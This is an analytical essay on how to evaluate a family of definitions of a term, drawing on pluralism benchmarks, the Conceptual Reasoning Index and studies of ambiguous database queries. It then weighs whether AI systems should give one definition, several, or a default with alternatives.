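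The dispute continues after 20 years. In April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he wanted Pluto to be a planet again (BGR, *NASA Chief Jared Isaacman Is Fighting To Make Pluto A Planet Again*). He said he wanted its American discoverer, Clyde Tombaugh, to get the credit he deserves, which is not a reason for preferring either definition. The planetary astronomer Paul Byrne goes further and says that all the dwarf planets are planets (Cooper, *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*, 2026). Readmitting Pluto on geophysical grounds could add more than 100 planets, including the Moon, according to Pearson's *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t* (2026).

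The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is too generous in calling the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet" largely unproblematic. If the resolution had limited the definition to naming, the union could still have named Eris, and planetary scientists would have had less to object to. Metzger and colleagues mention that a green bean is a fruit to a plant biologist but not to the public. Both uses of "fruit" continue without a vote to choose between them.

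## Judging a family of definitions as a whole

A family of definitions can be bad even if every member is good. Suppose an ecologist offers three definitions of diversity, the Hill numbers of orders 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Each is a sound measure, but all three rank a community of ten species, one of them dominant, above a community of four equally common species. None of them suits someone who wants to know how varied a community will look to a visitor.

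Five criteria cover most of what can go wrong with a family:

- Coverage: the family serves a large share of the term's reasonable meanings or purposes.
- Distinctness: the members differ from one another in ways that matter to somebody.
- No dominated member: no definition is matched or beaten by another on every criterion and beaten on at least one.
- True trade-off statements: what the author says each definition gains and gives up is correct.
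- Usability: a person who has to choose can find the definition that suits them.

An author can appear to meet any of these without improving the family, so each check needs a safeguard.

### Comparing a family with a reference list

Measuring coverage requires a list of reasonable meanings or purposes drawn up by someone other than the author. Sewon Min and colleagues built such lists for ordinary questions in AmbigQA (2020). Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may mean the London premiere, the general release or the DVD. For about 14,000 questions, annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and rewrote the question once for each, so that every version had a single answer. More than half of the questions were ambiguous. The researchers then scored a system on how many of the listed answers it found and on how many of its own answers were on the list.

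The second score prevents the most obvious kind of gaming. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call the two scores coverage and validity:

coverage = matches ÷ items on the reference list

validity = matches ÷ items the system produced

Suppose a reference list has six meanings of "expert", and a family of four definitions matches three of them. Coverage is 3/6, or 50 percent, and validity is 3/4, or 75 percent. If the author adds six more definitions and only one of them matches a fourth meaning, coverage rises to 67 percent, but validity falls to 40 percent. Judged by coverage alone, the family would seem to have improved.

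An author can also write one definition so loosely that it seems to match several meanings. "An expert is someone who has mastered a field" could mean that the person judges reliably, understands the field or is qualified in it. Applying the definitions to particular people exposes the problem, because it is unclear whether a witness who is nearly always right but cannot say why has "mastered a field".

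Validity has its own drawback, since it penalises a good definition that nobody had thought of. An early list of meanings of "confirms", for example, might have left out Carnap's two concepts. Someone should therefore examine each unmatched definition before counting it as a mistake, and add it to the list if it is reasonable.

### The Overton window

Many questions have no list of answers that an annotator could look up. For these, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, borrowed the term "Overton window" from political science, where it means the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. A question's Overton window is the set of all its reasonable answers. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains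 or combines all of them, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its responses are.

A family of definitions with full coverage is an Overton-pluralistic answer to the question "What does this word mean?" A definition can count as reasonable because of the evidence for it or because many people accept it. For example, a definition of "species" that a few specialists use for good reasons qualifies through the evidence, but a survey would probably miss it.

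Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested models against this idea. They recruited 1,208 people who roughly match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person received three of 60 questions, on subjects such as gun control, religion and family life, and did the following for each:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
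2. They rated how well the answers of eight language models represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it is at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints its answer covers, averaged over the questions.

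Adjusted for question difficulty, the scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. An answer that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it gives a score of 0.69, so the answers together still missed almost a third of the viewpoints. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

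A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, the voting produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the most popular one, held by 61 percent, and a mixed position held by 5 percent would score 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them. Oddly, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52 with weights, more than seven of the eight models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large groups, because people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

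Weighting definitions by popularity is usually a mistake. Very few people need a definition of dimension that works on Roy's space, but if a family of definitions doesn't include one, serving more people with other needs doesn't make up for the loss.

### Scores that depend on the judge

Surveys like this are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had a model predict the ratings. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each person's written statement and that person's ratings of other answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on a five-point scale. Predicting the average of the person's other ratings gave an error of 0.70 points, so the model did only slightly better.

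The reported rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores comes from tests that replaced the human ratings of one model at a time and kept those of the other seven. The rank correlation between the eight human scores and the eight predicted ones is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came seventh in the human scores and first in Gemini's predictions. The scores lie close together and cover only 15 questions, so neither order is very reliable, but the comparison gives only weak evidence that a model can stand in for the people whose views it estimates.

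The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to present more perspectives, and reports scores on the same 60 questions with a rewritten prompt for the judge. The original prompt asked, in effect, whether the whole answer read like the person's own view, which favours answers that take one side. The new one asks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view, which is closer to Sorensen and colleagues' definition. However, the team wrote the marking instructions for its own models, and its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

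### Who draws up the list

The list of reasonable answers depends heavily on who draws it up and how. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, took theirs from about 1,200 Reddit threads. Their method splits the comments into single claims, groups equivalent claims, and counts how many groups a model's answer covers. They found that models cover fewer viewpoints once the user has revealed a belief. A peer reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and ideologically skewed. Mundada and colleagues replied that they would describe their results as specific to Reddit, and that the method would work with other sources.

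Majer and colleagues used software to make the list. For each book, they grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews by similarity and treated each group as one point that a review can make. They then compared the models' reviews with 500 other human reviews of the same book. This second set is useful because it shows how much of the list a fresh group of people would cover. If a second panel of experts listed only 70 percent of the meanings that the first panel found, a family of definitions that covers 70 percent covers as much as one could expect.

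The person who runs the software still has to make choices, above all how finely to divide the list. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that politically contentious questions produced 9.6 viewpoints on average and the others 7.1. Every model scored lower on the contentious questions, which they attribute to the larger number of viewpoints. The same would happen with definitions, since a list with one entry for "high probability" is easier to cover than one with separate entries for thresholds of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids fixed categories by comparing models' texts with individual human responses, but a reader needs categories of some kind to know which meaning of a word is missing.

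A list can also include weak definitions too readily. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window leads to false balance, in which weak answers are presented as equal to strong ones. They suggest stating how much support each answer has. In a family of definitions, the trade-off statements can serve this purpose. For example, a definition of temperature based on what human skin detects may deserve an entry in a history of the concept, with a note that physicists have no use for it.

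Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies that measured coverage of viewpoints against evidence about what people think. All four used one list for a whole population, with no separate lists for countries or social groups. For definitions, the groups that matter most are probably professions. Lawyers, personnel managers and psychologists would each write a different list of the purposes of "expert". It would be better to have each group write its list before seeing the family, and to report coverage for each list separately, than to merge the lists. If a family covers 90 percent of what psychologists need and 20 percent of what lawyers need, an average of 55 percent would hide that the family is good for psychologists.

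### Checking the other criteria

The earlier tests for redundancy also measure distinctness, since they compare verdicts on the same cases. An author who picks the cases can make two nearly identical definitions look different, or hide a real difference. Somebody else should pick them, without seeing the definitions. An author may also mistakenly count one definition as two because it is worded differently. *PerSpectra*, a benchmark of arguments on 100 controversial topics, tests for this kind of mistake. It words each of its 762 positions in several ways, and one task is to count the distinct opinions in a set of texts. A similar test for definitions would have to compare verdicts as well as wording.

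Whether a member is dominated depends on the criteria. Sorensen and colleagues use the same relation to compare AI models, and call it a Pareto improvement when one model does at least as well as another on every objective and better on at least one. An author who wants to keep a dominated definition only has to add a criterion on which it scores best, such as having the fewest words. With enough criteria, almost no definition is dominated, so the author should fix the criteria before scoring the definitions.

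Besides wasting the reader's time, a dominated definition can bias their choice among the others. In some experiments on consumer choice, adding an option plainly worse than one of the others made people more likely to choose the better of the two, which researchers call the decoy effect. An author who favours one definition could exploit this effect by including a weaker version of it.

A reader can check trade-off statements by taking a random sample and redoing the proof or the count for each one. But an author can easily pass this check by making only a few safe statements. A family of four definitions needs about twelve, so an author who makes three and gets them all right has done a quarter of the work. The reader needs to know both the share of statements that are correct and the share of needed statements that the author made.

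Usability is the hardest criterion to judge by reading the definitions. When Agarwal and colleagues' two experts scored how relevant each specification was to practitioners, they were giving an opinion about other people's needs. A more direct test is to give people a task that calls for a particular definition, such as deciding whether a court should hear a certain witness, and record which definition they choose, how long they take, and whether people with the same task make the same choice. The test is easy to rig by repeating the wording of the right definition in the task. If a family has only one definition, everyone will also choose the right one, because there is no other option. So testers should also record whether the chosen definition led to a good decision, and compare the results with those of people who received only one definition.

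These criteria conflict. Adding definitions to a family tends to raise coverage but lower usability, and it makes near-duplicates more likely. An author therefore needs some way to decide when a family is large enough.

### Choosing without knowing the weights

The authors of a family rarely know how much each reader cares about each of Carnap's requirements. A booking website has the same problem when it can show only a few hotels to a customer who has not said how she weighs price against location. In 2010 Danupon Nanongkai and colleagues, who work on databases, proposed showing the few options that limit how much any customer could lose. They measured the loss by the regret ratio:

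regret ratio = (score of the best candidate − score of the best option shown) ÷ score of the best candidate

The score is a weighted sum that uses the customer's own weights. The relevant figure is the worst regret ratio over all possible weights.

Suppose four definitions have these scores out of 10, which are invented:

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
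| B | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 8 |

C dominates D because it equals D on similarity and beats it on the other two criteria, so the author can drop D. Suppose the author has room for only two definitions and keeps A and C. Someone who cares only about exactness would have chosen B, which scores 9. Their best remaining option is C, which scores 6, so their regret ratio is (9 − 6) ÷ 9, or 33 percent. No other weights give a larger loss. If the author keeps A and B, someone who cares only about fruitfulness gets 5 instead of 9, a loss of 44 percent. Keeping B and C causes the same loss for someone who cares only about similarity.

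These worst cases are people who care about one requirement and ignore the rest, and Olsson thinks that such people are not really doing explication. If every criterion must carry at least 20 percent of the weight, the losses are much smaller:

| Family | Worst loss, any weights | Worst loss, at least 20% on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 56% | 25% |
| A and B | 44% | 24% |
| B and C | 44% | 22% |
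| A and C | 33% | 14% |
| A, B and C | 0% | 0% |

A and C are the best pair in both columns. Whether to add B depends on whether anybody cares mainly about exactness and how much a third definition would burden everyone else. In the last column, C alone is barely worse than two of the pairs, so a badly chosen second definition adds almost nothing.

The method can miss a useful definition because a weighted sum assumes that strength on one requirement makes up for weakness on another, and for some purposes it doesn't. Suppose a fifth definition, E, scores 6 on everything. No other definition dominates it. But A, B and C together average 6, 6.3 and 6 on the three requirements, so whatever the weights, at least one of them does as well as E, and the regret ratio without E is still zero. Yet someone who refuses any definition with a score below 6 can use only E, because A, B and C each have a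 4 somewhere.

### If the scores are in dispute

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure similarity or fruitfulness out of 10. Different people will give different scores, and a 9 for similarity may not be worth as much as a 9 for exactness. The weights solve part of this problem. If somebody doubles every similarity score, halving the weight on similarity cancels the change, so the worst regret ratio over all weights stays the same.

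Moving the zero point does change the result. Suppose someone rates similarity from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, so that A, B and C score 19, 15 and 14. The differences between the scores stay the same, but the worst loss for the pair B and C falls from 44 percent to (19 − 15) ÷ 19, or 21 percent. B and C then replace A and C as the best pair. The percentages are meaningful only if a score of zero means that a definition has none of the quality, and it is hard to say what zero similarity or zero fruitfulness would be.

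A cautious author might therefore trust only the order of the definitions on each criterion. C still dominates D, because that comparison depends only on order. A, B and C each come first on one criterion, so removing any of them leaves somebody without their first choice. But the order doesn't show how much that person loses, so an author with room for only two definitions can't use it to decide which to cut.

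Rankings can also depend on a single point. If a second rater gives D a 5 for similarity, C no longer dominates it, and D returns to the family. By the regret ratio, D would still be unnecessary, because a mixture of four parts C to one part A scores at least as well as D on everything. The most sensible course is to collect scores from several people, repeat the calculation with each set, and cut a definition only if every set gives the same result. If the raters disagree on the order, the author should say so and keep the disputed definitions.

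### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Checking a family takes so much work that it would help if AI systems could do some of it. The nearest existing test is the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in August with collaborators at Anthropic. They define conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions where there is little empirical evidence and no practical way to verify the answer, so that people have to rely on argument. The index combines three benchmarks:

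- LMCA (60 percent of the index) measures how well a model rates arguments.
- ACCoRD (20 percent) measures whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A. It has about 14,000 such constraints, written by models, of which the index uses the 567 that people checked and approved.
- DTBench (20 percent) has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations in which someone can predict a model's behaviour or the model deals with near copies of itself. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, random guessing gets 40 percent of these right.

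LMCA contains 560 texts that each state a position, and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and risks from AI. Its premise is that people can often agree on whether an argument is good even if they can't agree on the conclusion. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments and others rated some of them, for a total of 2,140 ratings. An apparent forerunner, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, lists seven things that raters scored: strength, centrality to the position, correctness, clarity, dead weight, whether the argument sticks to a single issue, and overall quality. Each rating took at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour.

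According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. To estimate the highest possible score, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. From their agreement, the team estimates that a perfect rater would score about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. The ceiling for the whole index is about 91.

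The best model on 10 August 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.6 out of 100, give or take 2.1. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating in about a year. DTBench is already close to saturation, since Claude Fable 5 gets 98 percent of its questions right.

These results are good, but only as a measure of agreement with one small group of researchers, and mostly with one of them. A correlation also doesn't measure how strict a rater is. A model that rated every argument 20 points too high would have the same correlation, but it would be a poor judge of whether a definition is good enough to keep.

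The index doesn't test whether a model can judge a family of definitions, which is a different skill from rating objections to a single definition. Suppose a family contains two definitions of "expert", one that requires reliable judgment and another that also requires the ability to explain it. The objection that the second definition excludes a witness who is always right but can't say why is correct, clear and central to that definition. But it doesn't count against the family, because the first definition includes that witness. The family also lacks a definition based on qualifications. No objection to a single member would reveal this, so a model could rate every objection as the experts do and still miss the gap.

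### What a test for families would need

LMCA is still a useful precedent, because Cooper and colleagues found that a model can rate an argument against a position fairly accurately if it sees the rubric and the expert ratings of three other arguments against that position. A test for families of definitions could work the same way if experts first rated enough families to serve as examples. But if rating one argument can take half an hour, rating a family with four members and twelve trade-off statements might take a day.

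Planting known flaws would be cheaper. Experts could agree on, say, 50 good families and then damage a copy of each in one way:

- delete a member that serves a purpose no other member serves
- replace a member with a paraphrase of another
- add a dominated definition
- change a number in a trade-off statement, or reverse its direction.

In the test, a model would pick the better copy and explain why. The right answer is known in each case, even if people disagree about what "expert" or "species" really means. The flaws should vary in how easy they are to spot, and some pairs should be undamaged so that a model that always reports a problem doesn't score well.

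Consistency checks in the style of ACCoRD would catch some errors without an expert. If a model's output ranks definition 1 as admitting fewer cases than definition 2, and definition 2 as admitting fewer than definition 3, it shouldn't rank definition 1 as admitting more than definition 3. Many trade-off statements are comparisons of this kind. Passing such checks would not show that the statements are true, since false statements can also be consistent with each other.

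For the rest of the test, members of several professions would have to write their reference lists in advance, and people choosing a definition for a real task would have to try out the families. Mundada and colleagues found that models cover fewer views after a user reveals a belief, so some requests should be written as if from a user who clearly prefers one definition, to check whether the model still offers the others.

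The test should report the results for the five criteria separately. Combining them into one index would require weights, and people who use families of definitions disagree about weights as much as people who use single definitions do. A lawyer may want full coverage at any length, and a journalist may want two definitions that nobody can confuse.

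## Whether AI systems should deliver one definition or several

An AI system that can write a good family of definitions still has to decide how much of it to show. It could give one definition, as chatbots mostly do now, the whole family with its trade-off statements, or something in between. Hardly anyone has tested these options on definitions. The closest evidence comes from studies of people asking a computer questions about a database, where a single phrase often has two precise readings.

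### The average rental price per day

Suppose a shop rents out two films for $6 each, one for two days and the other for six. The average rental price per day could be the average of the two films' daily prices, ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00, or the total price divided by the total number of days, $12/8 = $1.50. Both are reasonable explicata of "average price per day".

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 204 cases like this. Each case had three wordings of a request that the models had to turn into a database query. One wording specified the first reading, one specified the second, and one left the choice open. The prompt told the models to state any assumption the request did not settle and to add queries for other readings.

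Even so, the models usually gave only one reading. In cases where a model could compute both readings when asked for each separately, it gave both in response to the open wording only 15 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the model. The models mentioned a choice of readings in 38 to 70 percent of all cases. In the film example, all four models averaged the daily prices, and two did not mention the alternative.

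Models also rarely ask which reading a person wants. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), 80 to 95 percent of responses answered without a clarifying question, although the models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it.

### Who should choose the weights

The main argument for delivering several definitions is that choosing among them is partly a value judgment. Carnap did not specify how to weigh his requirements against each other, so a system that delivers one definition has also chosen the weights for its user. Sorensen and colleagues argue more generally that a system that picks one reasonable answer may pick it arbitrarily or with bias. If the answer is fluent, the user has no reason to suspect this.

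The hidden choice can affect everything that people build on the answer. Xu and colleagues cite an influential economic study reporting that high public debt slows growth. The study averaged growth within each country first, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. Weighting every year equally and fixing errors in the data raised the estimate of average growth in high-debt countries from −0.1 to 2.2 percent a year, so the averaging method may explain only part of the gap.

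But this argument shows only that people should have a say in the choice. A user can state a purpose and receive one definition that suits it. Sorensen and colleagues call a model "steerable" if it can answer faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies. They also describe "distributional" pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as some population would. This would work badly for definitions, because two coworkers could receive different definitions of the same word without knowing it.

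Offering several definitions doesn't guarantee that the reader thinks about the choice. An article on the blog of the American Philosophical Association (2026) argues that people who let a language model fill in the details of their idea avoid working out what they really think. The article is about philosophical writing, but its point also applies to definitions. Someone who picks one of five definitions because it sounds best has avoided the same work as someone who accepts the only definition offered.

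### The cost of checking

The main argument for delivering one definition is that people have to check whatever the system produces. In the study of AI-written specifications by Agarwal and colleagues, each expert spent about 15 hours on three specifications of one concept, or about five hours each. At that rate, five definitions would take 25 hours, and the reader would still have to check about twenty trade-off statements.

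The problem will grow if AI systems produce more. Cooper and colleagues expect that once models match human experts at reducing AI risks, AI output in that area might far exceed what people produce unaided. Much of that work is conceptual and so hard to verify.

Mathematics is an easier case because a computer can check some of the output. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors. But Lean checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions. Somebody still has to read the definitions, because if one does not express the intended idea, Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong thing.

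Delivering one definition saves less work than it seems to, because somebody still has to compare it with the alternatives to know that it is the best available. A reviewer who sees only the chosen definition skips that comparison by trusting the system to have made it well. That is sensible if little depends on the result, but much less so if the definition will go into a law or a widely used test.

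Agarwal and colleagues make a more modest case for AI-written definitions, offering theirs as a starting point for people to refine. They argue that many evaluators would otherwise work with no definition at all, so even an imperfect one gives them something to criticise. This is a good reason to deliver at least one definition, but it doesn't show that one is enough.

### Decisions that need one definition

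People who apply a law, a threshold or a test need to know which definition counts. A website that removes hateful posts, for example, has to either keep or delete each post, and the International Astronomical Union had to decide which procedure to use for naming Eris.

A single rule can still use several definitions. A website could delete a post that is hateful on both a broad and a narrow definition, keep a post that is hateful on neither, and send the rest to a human reviewer. A safety rule could require a factory to stop if any one of three measures of pollution exceeds its limit. Somebody has to write down how the definitions combine, and that combination is the definition the rule uses. The separate definitions are useful while people are drafting the rule, but the person who applies it needs only the combined one.

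Similarly, a test needs one definition per question, but it is fair only if the question makes that definition clear. BIRD, a widely used benchmark for database questions, has one official answer per question. Xu and colleagues found 79 BIRD questions whose wording allowed a second reading that gave a different answer. The four models got 25 percent of them right by the benchmark's standard, and 57 percent if either reading counted. Another BIRD question is about how many accounts in North Bohemia had made transactions with a certain bank. The official answer is 2,260 because it counts an account again for each matching record. Counting each account once gives 55.

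Xu and colleagues note that the people who write a benchmark tend to make such choices the same way throughout. A system that learns from their examples can pick up the convention even if nobody decided that it should.

Another argument for one definition is that a list lets a system avoid committing itself. If a system gives five definitions of "expert" and recommends none, an objection to one will rarely apply to the rest, and the list as a whole is hard to criticise because it makes no claim about which definition to use. One remedy is to require the system to recommend one for a stated purpose, such as deciding which witnesses a court should hear. People can then argue that the recommendation is wrong.

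### What a list leaves out

A system can also steer its reader by leaving definitions off the list. Suppose it lists only A and B from the earlier table of invented scores. Someone who cares about fruitfulness will choose A and feel they chose freely, although C would have suited them much better.

An experiment in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) suggests that people can settle for the better of two poor options. Some participants saw an explanation that compared the AI system's suggestion with an alternative, and others saw an explanation of the suggestion alone. Both groups relied too much on the system at similar rates. The researchers think this is because the alternative was even worse whenever the suggestion was wrong, but they did not test this explanation separately.

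AI-written lists are likely to have gaps. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, explicitly telling ordinary models to cover several perspectives improved their answers only marginally. A single definition omits even more, but a reader can easily guess that others exist, while a list of four looks complete.

Having the system build its list from published work could reduce the gaps. In his 2024 essay *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl argues that the most useful near-term role for AI in philosophy is to map existing positions. In a pilot study, he had GPT-4o read 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI. It extracted 6,059 positions, each with a definition drawn from the text and a score from −1 to 1 for how strongly the author argued against or for it. He then plotted the articles so that those with similar subjects and positions lay close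 together.

A map like this for "species" could show which biologists use which definition, though it would contain only definitions that somebody has already proposed. Noichl doubts that models can produce interesting philosophy themselves. These doubts rest partly on informal tests of models from 2024 and may no longer hold, but the map would be useful either way.

### How people handle several answers

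Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied what happens when people receive advice from several AI systems at once. In their first study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants first made their own prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Every adviser was right in 70 percent of the cases.

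Three advisers helped more than one adviser did in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on income rose from about 71 to 74 percent, and median accuracy on dating rose from about 64 to 68 percent. Accuracy on reoffending did not differ significantly. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task, although the dating result came close to significance.

How much the advisers agreed also mattered. When five advisers split four to one, participants' final predictions were more accurate than their first ones in every task, but when the split was three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly in any task. Some participants said that disagreement among the advisers confused them.

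Agreement also had a drawback. In the income task with three advisers, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 percent of the time, on average, when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60 percent when only two were wrong.

These results are only suggestive for definitions, because each prediction had a right answer that the advisers were effectively voting on, whereas two definitions of "expert" can both be good. Still, the results suggest keeping families of definitions small. They also give another reason to remove near-duplicates, since three versions of one definition could look like three advisers who agree. An even split with no recommendation seems to be the least helpful thing to show people. Researchers could directly test how well people choose among definitions by giving them a purpose and a family of definitions, then recording how often they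 choose the one that suits the purpose.

### When a family beats the best single definition

A small calculation shows why that rate matters. In the earlier invented scores for similarity, exactness and fruitfulness, A has 9, 4 and 5, B has 5, 9 and 4, and C has 4, 6 and 9. Suppose there are three equally likely users, each of whom cares about only one requirement.

1. If the system delivers only C, the three users get 4, 6 and 9, which is 6.33 on average. A and B would each give an average of 6, so C is the best single definition.
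2. If the system delivers all three and everyone picks the right one, everyone gets 9.
3. If everyone picks at random, the average is the average of all nine scores, 55/9, or 6.11. This is slightly worse than C alone.
4. If everyone picks a wrong member, at random, the average is (5 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 5 + 4)/6, or 4.67.

Let r be the share of users who pick the right member. The family averages 9r + 4.67(1 − r), which is more than 6.33 if r is above about 38 percent. Random picking gives an r of 33 percent, so users need to do only slightly better than chance.

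The result changes if the effort of reading and checking the extra definitions is equivalent to each user losing one point. The family then has to reach 7.33, and r has to be above about 62 percent.

These users are extreme cases. Suppose instead that each user puts 60 percent of the weight on a favourite requirement and 20 percent on each of the others.

| | Users who care about one requirement | Users with 60/20/20 weights |
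|---|---|---|
| C alone | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Family, everyone picks the right member | 9 | 7.27 |
| Family, everyone picks at random | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| Family, everyone picks a wrong member | 4.67 | 5.53 |
| Share of right picks needed to beat C | 38% | 46% |
| Share needed if review costs one point | 62% | Impossible |

With the milder weights, even perfect choices improve on C by only 0.93 points, which is less than the points lost to review. The case for a family of definitions therefore depends on both how much its users differ and how well they choose.

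The choice also depends on how common each kind of user is. If 80 percent of users care only about fruitfulness and 10 percent care about each of the other requirements, C alone gives an average of 8.2. Without any deduction for the effort of reviewing the definitions, offering the family does better only if more than 82 percent of users pick correctly.

The calculation assumes that the system knows the scores and the mix of users, which it needs to identify C as the best single definition. It also treats wrong picks as random, but people may tend to choose the first definition on the list, or the second best for their purpose, which would do less harm. It ignores the confusion that can arise when users of different definitions read one another's work, which counts against offering the family. It also ignores the chance that the system has made a mistake in C, which an alternative might help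 somebody notice.

### A default with alternatives

A system can recommend one definition, list the others briefly, and say when to switch. For the earlier example of a nature reserve, it might write: "Use the number of species, because the reserve exists to prevent extinctions. If you want to know how varied it will look to visitors, use the Hill number of order 2 instead. On that measure the land outside the reserve is more diverse."

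A default does well in the calculation above. Suppose the system recommends C, and users with a single concern switch only if they recognise a definition that suits them better. If a share p of users can do this, the average is 6.33 + 2.67p, which is never worse than C alone. If reviewing the definitions takes one point off the average, p has to be above only about 38 percent to beat C alone, compared with 62 percent for a list without a default. This assumes that nobody switches away from C by mistake. However, people often stay with a default without thinking, so the system still has a lot of influence over the result.

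Xu and colleagues built something close to this for database questions. Their method has four steps:

1. The model lists the readings of the request, if there is more than one.
2. It answers each reading separately.
3. The system runs every query, drops any that fail, and shows identical results only once.
4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

The method returned every reading more often than giving a single answer did, by 63 percentage points on the study's own open requests and by 29 points on the ambiguous questions in another benchmark. It did not lower precision on clear requests, and it needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked the user to clarify.

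However, Xu and colleagues used a simulated user who always recognised the right reading. This assumes that p is 100 percent, so the experiment can't show whether real people would choose well, and the paper leaves that question to future work. They also used the first answer as the default, without giving a reason to prefer it or a condition for switching.

They also found that adding the user's chosen reading to the request as one extra clause, and leaving the rest alone, gave the right result for 81 percent of the readings. Many systems instead rewrite the whole request. Two methods of rewriting did 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points worse, mostly because they lost some other requirement, such as a formula or a column. Similarly, once someone has chosen a definition of "expert", it is probably safer to add it to the original question than to have a model rewrite the question around it.

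### Asking about the purpose first

The system can also ask what the definition is for and then deliver one that suits. If the user's answer lets the system identify the right definition as often as the user would have picked it from a list, the average score is the same as for delivering several definitions, but the user has only one to review.

When a request contains several vague words, asking questions works better than listing definitions. An example in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) involves both "performance" and "seniority". Seniority could mean age, rank or joining date, and each of these needs a threshold. If there were three options each for the meaning of performance, the meaning of seniority and the threshold, a complete list would have 27 entries, but three questions would be enough. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) limit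 their lists to five readings and suggest that questions may work better when there are more.

But asking users about their purpose takes their time, and people who are just starting to think about a term may not know what it is yet. They may learn what they want by seeing two definitions classify the same case differently. An author writing for many readers also can't answer for all of them. Questions are therefore most useful to a user who has a particular decision to make.

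### Showing a family only when the verdicts differ

A third option is to deliver several definitions only when they give different verdicts on cases that matter to the user. Xu and colleagues examined 664 BIRD questions that left a choice open, such as whether to count records or people. Choosing the other reading changed the answer to 156 of them (23 percent). For the rest, one answer was enough for the current data, although a tie or a duplicate record in later data could make the choice matter.

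Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to give more answers when a request is ambiguous. "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" is ambiguous because the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. For ambiguous requests, the training rewarded the model for the share of valid answers it found. For clear requests, it rewarded the share of the model's answers that were valid, so every needless alternative lowered the reward. The trained model covered more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with. They prefer separate answers because one long answer that blends the readings can overwhelm users and can't work if the readings contradict each other.

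This is harder to do with definitions, because there is usually no database to run them on. The user would have to supply cases or trust the system to choose them well. But good cases could save the user a lot of work. In the earlier example, where two definitions of "expert" disagreed about only four people, a user could start with those four without first comparing the definitions in the abstract.
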